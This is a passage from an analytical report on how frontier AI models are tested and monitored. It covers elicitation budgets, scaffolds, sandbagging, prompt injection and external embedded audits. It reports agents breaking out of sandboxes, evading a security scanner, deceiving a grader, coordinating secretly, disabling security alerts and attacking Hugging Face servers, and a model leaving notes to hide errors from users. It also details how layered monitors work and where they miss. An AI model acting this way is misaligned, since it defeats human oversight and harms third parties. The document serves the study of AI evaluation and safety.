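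Cybersecurity is more worrying. The Decoder reported that models solved about 8% of UK AISI's cyber tasks only with more than ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. On 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

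Raising a model's token budget takes more money and computing but few staff hours, so under-elicitation caused by too small a budget isn't a strong argument for months of testing. But it is a reason not to reuse an old budget, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from extra tokens. The same limit can therefore understate each generation's abilities by more than the last.

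It is harder to decide how much feedback to give the model during a test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. Feedback is realistic in tests of cyberattacks, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It may be unrealistic in tests of whether a novice can follow laboratory instructions, since the novice might not find out about a mistake for weeks.

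A model's score also depends on the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold could change one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on a test of tasks for AI assistants. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 coding problems. The best scaffold solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all of them. Some of the gain from 147 to 184 comes from having five chances at each problem instead of one, so 184 overstates what a single better scaffold would achieve.

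METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the specialised coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Neither agent improved on the time horizons METR's scaffolds produced for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's reusable scaffolds therefore seem to have been good enough for this kind of measurement.

### Reuse, early starts and safety margins

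Developers can reply that they don't need to start elicitation from scratch for each model. They keep their scaffolds, prompts and methods for removing refusals, and they can begin work long before outsiders get access. They can also leave a safety margin below the dangerous level.

METR's results with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 support the argument for reuse. METR also used one scaffold, Triframe, for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, though it warned that other scaffolds might have brought out much more. The o1-preview case shows that reuse can fail when a new kind of model arrives. The evidence is mixed on whether the problem fades as models improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found smaller gains for stronger models, but in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. The researchers had predicted the opposite before the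 test.

The argument about early starts is also reasonable, because a short final round of testing could follow months of elicitation. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout o3's training and on intermediate checkpoints, and used custom training, scaffolds and prompting where relevant. It then ran a final automated set on the release candidates. But if later training changed how the model used its tools, testers would need at least one more round of reading and fixing.

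OpenAI argues for a safety margin in its Preparedness Framework. The company tries to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model by using the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to account for this uncertainty and reassess its tests as methods improve.

The framework's description of this approach doesn't give the size of the allowance, which makes the promise hard to assess. Suppose a developer's threshold is 60% on some test and its model scores 50%. An allowance of ten points would be smaller than the average gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Even an allowance equal to the average gain would be too small for many models, because the gains varied widely. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 points,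 plus or minus 11.0.

A margin in percentage points works even less well for tasks like The Last Ones, where a model may never finish with 20 million tokens but succeed with 30 million. Developers could instead plot the score against the token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and check whether the score is still rising at the limit. If it is, the limit is holding the score down, and they can raise the limit or assume a higher score.

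METR's procedure includes two ways to check a margin afterwards. Another team can try to raise the model's score, or the evaluators can compare their projection with what later systems achieve. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex resembles the first check, and it found no gain. The closest case to the second is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon METR measured at 2 hours 42 minutes. That was consistent with the trend and with METR's earlier forecast from GPT-5.

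These results are reassuring, but they don't test OpenAI's own allowance. The comparison with Codex-Max also tests a forecast about the next model more than how much ability METR had missed in GPT-5. The forecast's range of 75 to 350 minutes is wide enough to hide a large error. OpenAI could check its allowance directly by retesting o3 with current scaffolds and budgets and publishing how far the scores had moved since April 2025.

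A margin based on ordinary gains would not cover sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. METR acknowledges that its set-up isn't robust to this. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on ability, however thorough they are. For misuse, testers only need to find what people could get out of the model, so more effort brings them closer. But a misaligned model acting on its own could use abilities that no tester had found, and another month of the same elicitation might not reveal them.

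## New modalities and agents that existing tests miss

Elicitation can raise a model's score on a developer's existing tests, but it can't reveal a danger that none of them measures. Tests tend to miss dangers this way when a model gains a new modality, such as speech, or starts to act as an agent.

Faster software can't close gaps in what a test covers. The chance of missing a flaw in n trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is how often the flaw appears in the test, which can differ from how often it appears in use. If the test never gives the model an opportunity to show the flaw, p is zero and testers will miss it whether they run ten trials or ten million. A question-and-answer test, which sends written prompts and grades written replies, doesn't cover what a model does with a voice, a web browser or a message from another agent.

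### Speech, images and video

Some failures of a voice model appear only in the audio. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o reported that, in rare cases during testing, the voice mode replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A transcript of such a reply could look normal. OpenAI added software that checks whether each reply is still in the approved voice, and measured how reliably it detected a change.

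OpenAI also converted existing text tests to speech by having software read the questions aloud. This was an easy way to check whether the model refused harmful requests as reliably when they were spoken. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that synthetic speech leaves out things like background noise, and that the model's own audio can have faults that don't show up in text. The converted tests only covered risks already tested in text, so voice imitation needed a separate test.

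GPT-4o's red-teaming continued for weeks after the model's release in May 2024. But the first small group of users got the new voice mode only at the end of July, so for speech, all of this testing came before deployment.

Adding a picture can make a harmless question harmful. "Who is this?" could help a stalker if the user attaches a photograph of a stranger, and text-only tests can't include that request. In 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, reported tests of whether the model refused to identify people. Video adds the danger of realistic footage of real people doing things they never did. Outside red-teamers tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, from September to December 2024, the month of its release.

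### Computer use and memory

An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, which may include hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as sending the user's private data somewhere. This attack is called prompt injection. It can't occur in a simple question-and-answer test, where all the text comes from one user. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it could browse, fill in forms and run code. Its system card reported tests of whether the agent resisted instructions planted in web pages.

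Agents can also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI described an agent that had been told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. The same model might well have answered no if a text test had asked whether it should switch off security alerts. The system cards for GPT-6.2 describe tests that put agents in lifelike workplaces and check whether they destroy things, leak private data or do more than they are allowed to.

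If an agent has memory, an instruction it picks up from a web page on Monday could influence what it does for the user on Friday. Most text tests would miss this because they start each conversation afresh. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off because an attacker could have used prompt injection to extract what the model remembered.

Switching off the memory feature doesn't guarantee that agents have no memory. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes into shared infrastructure, often as a kind of external memory. Some of the other agents that came across the notes inferred that they could use the same service to work together. The alignment tests that OpenAI listed for GPT-6.2 in December don't mention memory by name, though the list is only a selection. One of them checks whether an agent carries out unauthorised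 requests from other agents.

### Long unattended tasks

The length of a task matters because a model may behave differently after hours of failure. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, whatever has happened before. It then has about a 9% chance of breaking one during a 48-hour task. Testers could discover this with short tasks, because 3,000 ten-minute tasks add up to 500 hours and would produce about one violation. But if the model starts looking for forbidden methods only after two hours of being blocked, none of the short tasks will reveal the problem.

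OpenAI's experience in 2026 with a model built to work on its own for very long periods is closer to the second case. The model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the sealed environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying.

In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the task's public instructions said to submit them to a GitHub page. The model followed the public instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could submit there. On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security scanner that blocked it. It wrote openly about what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning.

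OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had observed into tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, and training it to remember them helped it stay within its limits. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole task, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process the model had permission to stop.

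OpenAI concluded that tests should resemble real tasks in length. Extra machines can't shorten a single attempt, so a two-week task takes two weeks to test. Testers can save some time by starting a model partway through a recorded task, but the model then inherits choices it didn't make. For agents that work for weeks, a responsible testing period might have to grow even as the rest of the pipeline gets faster.

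### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests hacking ability by giving a model a software vulnerability to turn into a working attack. The model proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards off to measure the model's actual ability.

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on this test. They ran on several models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production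 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents started to cheat largely because some of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's internal tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But they believed the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they organised projects to deceive it. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

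Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They analysed more than a thousand transcripts with AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training, so the explanation of how the models learned to behave this way comes from OpenAI's own review, which found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during training.

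An ExploitGym score records whether an agent captured the flag, but it doesn't measure whether the agent kept to its task or contacted agents it was meant to be isolated from. OpenAI could have run ExploitGym every day for a year and learned more precisely how well its models could hack, without measuring either of those behaviors.

Testing agents one at a time wouldn't have helped, because they reached some results together that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Tests with small groups might also have missed the behaviour. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and others would join once it existed. A test with 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of producing a board, while a test with 30,000 would have about a 95% chance.

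OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule requiring new tests only for much larger models would probably not have applied to it.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had already seen parts of this behaviour. On 12 May, an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note in a shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

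In early July the agents' activity disabled the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents created a new message board using a different method. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By late June, a longer test would have added little because OpenAI already had the evidence. Someone with the authority to stop the run needed to recognise that agents secretly working together was a safety problem. This failure resembles the lack of time to interpret results in short testing periods,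 but it happened during research on a model with no release date.

### Paying for each surprise once

Developers can reply that every new technology brings surprises, and that each one makes the test suite better. Discovering that agents might form a message board took much more effort than checking later models for it does, because software can run the new test on every release. If this is right, testing can safely become quicker as developers gain experience, and the incidents of 2026 are part of how a pipeline matures.

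Models that improved on OpenAI's incident-based tests also behaved more safely in use, which gives this argument some support. In one of the tests OpenAI added after the attack, messages on a board tell the model to do something it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 52% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*.

The same post reports that the improvement was only two- to threefold in tests set in realistic work environments. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the post reports almost no difference for milder kinds. Its author takes this as a sign that OpenAI trained away the particular failures it had seen but not their common cause. That is plausible, but the tests modelled on the incident may instead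 be easier for the model to recognise as tests, which would also produce a zero.

Even if the new tests keep their value, which the decay of older suites makes doubtful, a lesson learned in one setting may not carry over to another. By 20 July OpenAI had been running its long-task model under the new monitoring for several weeks, and it knew that a persistent model would look for ways out of a sandbox. But it met a worse version of this problem in another part of the company, in the cybersecurity tests where the attack began. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active in those tests.

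Risks can also come from combinations of features. OpenAI attributed the incident to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents. Speech, images, computer use, memory, long tasks and groups of agents make 15 possible pairs, and a seventh feature would add six more. A developer that wrote one test for each feature would leave every pair untested. Most pairs are probably harmless, but someone has to work out which ones aren't, and running the old tests faster doesn't automate that work.

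The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thinks that finding failures while models are in use can work if developers use those failures to identify the underlying problem. He writes that a developer that only patches each new case is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's plans go somewhat beyond patches, and include training models to ignore instructions from unverified channels and running audits meant to find failures that no existing test covers. It will take several more generations of models to show whether these measures fix the underlying problems.

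### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI now relies on monitoring as well as tests. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers. Lightweight software first looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the suspicious cases, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. In sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

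The first layer can miss failures it wasn't designed to notice, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that this layer passes. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears in one agent's work and the first layer misses it, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the first layer misses it in 60 agents, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is about 95%. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a problem that spreads among hundreds of agents, but it will usually miss one that happens once.

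OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the original breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes that warning would have given its staff time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

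OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI noted that no independent validation had been published. OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident, so success on the July recording is weaker evidence than success on something new. The monitors did catch a new incident in September, when a model in a training run reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI then paused some of its training. But the September incident was another escape to the internet, so it doesn't show how the monitors would handle a different type of failure.

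The alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. An alert reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June, but the run continued. Under the new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, by OpenAI's estimate. It also moves some of the safety work from before a model is first used to while it is in use. This suits a small internal trial that the developer can stop, but it works less well for failures that do immediate damage or happen on computers the developer doesn't control. Another method, described by OpenAI researchers, detects failures from users' reactions in conversation. That can work for a chatbot, but an agent working alone overnight has no user to react.

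### Features and tests compared

OpenAI developed its tests for speech before it released the feature. The company could delay voice mode because it was a separate product with its own launch date, and it could leave memory out of ChatGPT agent for the same reason. A developer that builds a feature deliberately can test it before release, even if that takes months.

The failures of 2026 came from abilities that had no release date, so there was no obvious time to demand a test. Persistence increased as models improved at long tasks, and OpenAI thinks that unofficial cooperation grew out of training with an official tool for working in teams. The first note on a message board dates from 12 May. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI released with results from the new tests, began to reach customers 16 weeks later, on 3 September. That was about six and a half weeks after 20 July, when OpenAI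 concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the attack.

In September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. If about one new kind of failure appears each month and building a test takes six weeks, one or two tests will be unfinished at any time. This estimate is rough because the six reports may overlap and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. It also leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet.

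OpenAI's tests for this kind of ability lagged behind its models in 2026. There is little reason to think OpenAI was unusual, though other developers have published less to judge by. In December it was still working to extend its tests to longer interactions and realistic research work, five months after reporting failures in those conditions. A developer could narrow the gap by treating a large increase in how long a model will work, or in how many copies run together, as a new feature with its own tests and launch decision. The automated suite would still run in days, but the model would have to wait until the missing tests were built.

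## Outside evaluators and the versions they test

A developer can't build a missing test until somebody notices that it is missing, and its own staff may all overlook the same thing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "blind spots" as one reason for using outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outsiders can't replace internal testers, who know their own systems better, but that outsiders are particularly valuable when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. How much outsiders can find depends on how much time they have, how much access to the model the developer gives them, and whether they test the version people will use.

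### From first access to report

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what the evaluator will examine and on what terms. The developer then provides access, usually through a private connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read replies, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning visible or the safety filters switched off. Grey-box access adds further permissions, such as fine-tuning the model and seeing the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change the model's internal activity.

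The depth of access to a model affects how long testing takes. A black-box evaluator may need tens of thousands of attempts to see a rare dangerous answer. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular short answer without waiting for it to appear.

Once the connection works, the evaluator runs its tests, reads the transcripts and investigates anything odd. It may also ask how its results compare with the developer's. OpenAI once gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. The evaluator then writes its report, and the developer may check it for confidential information before either publishes the findings.

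Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on a release. An evaluator whose access ends on release day can do the first test but not the retest. OpenAI had METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. That might be enough time to adjust a filter, but it leaves little time to retrain the model and have METR retest it.

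Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less have little time for new tests and reruns, and usually can't adapt old tests to the model or build a scaffold for it. A hurried evaluator may underestimate a danger, but may also overestimate one that a second run would have disproved.

Charnock and colleagues drew these conclusions from published evaluation reports, earlier research and conversations with experts. Nobody has given several teams the same model for different lengths of time, such as one, three and six weeks, and counted what each found. The conclusions are plausible, and METR's unfinished work on o1-preview supports them, but they don't show how many dangerous abilities evaluators have missed because their access was short.

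Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little extra information might suit a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model whose abilities have jumped. This is consistent with the companies' argument about small steps, as long as the step is small.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and its testing is not evidence for or against the model.

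Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised the problem of evaluation awareness in connection with the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need deeper access to deal with evaluation awareness.

More days of the same tests would not have helped with Opus 4.6, because the model would have kept recognising them. Apollo needed time to invent new experiments, and whether Anthropic cut a corner by releasing the model without them depends on how long they would have taken. If Apollo could have built them in three weeks, Anthropic gave up useful evidence to avoid a modest delay, but it would be unreasonable to expect one release to wait for a year of research. Anthropic also ran its own behavioural tests, though the model could recognise those too.

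Apollo's second checkpoint arrived on 26 January, eight weekdays before the release. To give Apollo the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice with that checkpoint, Anthropic would have had to hold the model until about 23 February. Anthropic could instead have kept its release date and given Apollo a checkpoint on 8 January, but Apollo would then have spent most of its time on a version several weeks older than the one people received.

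### Early checkpoints and released models

When critics objected in 2025 that OpenAI tested checkpoints instead of the released models, the company called the two nearly identical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. It didn't say how many days each assessor had with each version.

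Two checkpoints saved a day apart can be "nearly identical", but that description can be badly wrong if a stage of training separates them. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 misbehaved far less at release than before its safety training. Further training can also make behaviour worse, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor.

To justify its answer, OpenAI would need to show what training followed the checkpoint and that the two versions behave alike on the evaluator's measures. Similar scores on general benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because a model can keep its mathematical ability while its refusals weaken.

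It takes many trials to show that two versions behave alike. Suppose testers hold 500 conversations with each version, and both break a rule in 10 of them, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the rates is still about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the released version could be breaking the rule nearly twice as often as the tested one. With 10,000 conversations each, the interval shrinks to about 0.4 points. Software can run that many in a day or two, so a developer has little excuse for skipping the comparison.

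The comparison also has to include the software around the model. An evaluator that tests a checkpoint without web search learns little about how the released product will respond to instructions hidden in web pages, even if the model is the same.

The companies' other argument, that early testing saves time at the end, is stronger. Suppose an evaluator needs 15 days to build scaffolds and fix its tests, and 5 days to test the final version and read the results. If it does the first part on an early checkpoint while the developer is still training the model, the release waits 5 days instead of 20. This is a gain in efficiency, but the evaluator still has to repeat the measurements on the release candidate. A developer that skips the last 5 days saves time by leaving out the tests of the model it releases.

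Outsiders can't check any of this unless the developer gives them access to both the tested version and the released one. Charnock and colleagues recommend sustained access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, so that other researchers can repeat an evaluation. Keeping the tested checkpoint available for a few months after release would also let evaluators measure how far it differed from the released model.

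### Testing the training instead of the final model

Apollo Research has gone further, arguing that even perfect access to the released version isn't enough. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, it wrote that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

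Apollo listed three limits of final testing. A model can do harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how its staff react to an alert. The model may also recognise the tests.

The Hugging Face case supports the first two points well. One of the two main models in the attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so it would never have had a final round of pre-release tests. Apollo had tested the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Under the date 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. By then agents were already using the message board that led to the attack. Apollo's finding gave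 no warning of this, though it may have been correct, since Apollo compared one model with others and didn't test hundreds of agents working together.

UK AISI has a related proposal to test models at intervals throughout their life. It would retest a model when the model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training; when a developer adds tools or lets the model take in longer texts; and when outside research gives users new ways to bring out the model's abilities.

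Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, escapes detection in final tests only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does so visibly while people are watching. Its reasoning must also be too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other situations.

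A model might meet both conditions at the end of training but not in the middle. It could start to reason openly about deceiving its graders, and further training could then teach it to stop writing this down. An evaluator with only the final version would see nothing wrong, but one who had examined a mid-training checkpoint might have read that reasoning. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, but thinks it likely enough to justify making such assessments standard.

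Its proposal has three parts, which require increasing trust or different skills:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test versions of the model from several points in training. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints themselves, which lets them follow up what they find.
- In data inspections, they examine what the model learned from, including the tasks, the rewards and records of its attempts. This can show whether training actually rewarded deception or whether the model merely showed it in a test.
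- In process reviews, they examine the developer's decisions during training, such as what staff did when they saw a warning sign.

The process reviews address a problem that a developer could create through reasonable decisions. Each time staff see bad behaviour, they change the training until it disappears. Some of those changes will remove the cause, but others may only teach the model to hide it. If each of 20 repairs has an independent 5% chance of only hiding the problem, the chance that at least one did so is about 64%. The final tests would still look clean, because staff had kept changing the model until it passed them.

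Apollo suggests starting small to protect trade secrets. A developer could share only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or let evaluators practise on an old training run that competitors would no longer find valuable.

The assessments also wouldn't necessarily delay a release. Apollo observes that ordinary pre-release testing delays the launch because it needs a final or nearly final model, while outsiders can examine training as it happens. If this works, the companies could keep short final tests and still have months of outside scrutiny. A serious problem found late in training would still force the developer to choose between fixing it and releasing on schedule.

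Apollo's argument calls for caution, partly because Apollo intends to carry out these assessments and benefits if they become standard. Apollo also concedes that nobody has yet seen a coherent scheming model emerge outside an experiment, which makes it hard to know whether a method for finding one works. And the argument is mainly about misaligned models. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the released product, so for misuse the final version and its safeguards remain the right things to test.

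### The four pilots at OpenAI

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

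| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under human control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | A handful of models; no publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
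| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | One training run; the two sides hadn't settled the scope of a further study of monitoring |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and fix problems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has the largest announced commitment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days if all six work full time. The team can study relevant code and training data, intermediate checkpoints, and records of the model's attempts, including its reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers much of what Apollo asked for in July.

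A worrying example has already emerged for one of the questions Apollo will study. UA.News reported that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. The same rule applies when OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two planned reports. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

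Conversations with staff are harder to use. According to passages quoted by thezvi, Apollo told readers that it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

Transluce was to start its six-week assessment in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace.

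The ban on publishing results about internal models means the public wouldn't see a finding about a model like the research model in the Hugging Face attack. The finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's full report. Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It expects to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, and OpenAI has said this second study will include how test results inform decisions to release a model, the part most relevant to the dispute over short testing.

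METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it studies, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Goodfire's work is the least like an independent audit, and thezvi compared it to contract work for OpenAI. It could still make the models safer, since finding faults for the developer's engineers is useful even without public reporting.

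### Whether this is employee-level access

An ordinary OpenAI employee can read internal messages and ask a colleague a question. None of the outside assessors can see the company's internal Slack, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

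These rules affect what evaluators can find. Some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who read the relevant internal messages could have learned about the board at once, while one with only checkpoints and training data would have had to rediscover it and might have been working on another run. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe embedded observers could have prevented the attack. Someone at OpenAI would also have had to act on the observers' warning.

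Thezvi welcomed the pilots but objected that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, found the scope of METR's work extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. Tomek Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, and wondered why they had to, given what Altman had already promised. All three had a dispute with OpenAI, but they had also seen the negotiations or the earlier investigation from the inside.

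OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some of the limits. Apollo itself distinguishes data that is valuable only in bulk, which a developer can protect by limiting downloads, from secrets that fit into a sentence. Once an evaluator has read such a secret in a chat message, no technical control can take it back. The same evaluators may also work for competitors. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) pointed out that if the evidence is restricted, other people may be unable to check how the evaluators reached their conclusions.

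By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI considered the whole scope of the evaluation to be part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale sided with Apollo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

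Chen and Meinke may be describing the same arrangement. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess its four claims in two stages, but had specified Apollo's access only for the first. Chen's word "initial" fits that plan, and Meinke's complaint makes sense if OpenAI no longer intends a second stage as broad as Apollo expected. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused. Apollo's final report should make this clearer, because the agreement allows Apollo to list the questions it couldn't assess.

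### Anthropic's pledge and the US government's access

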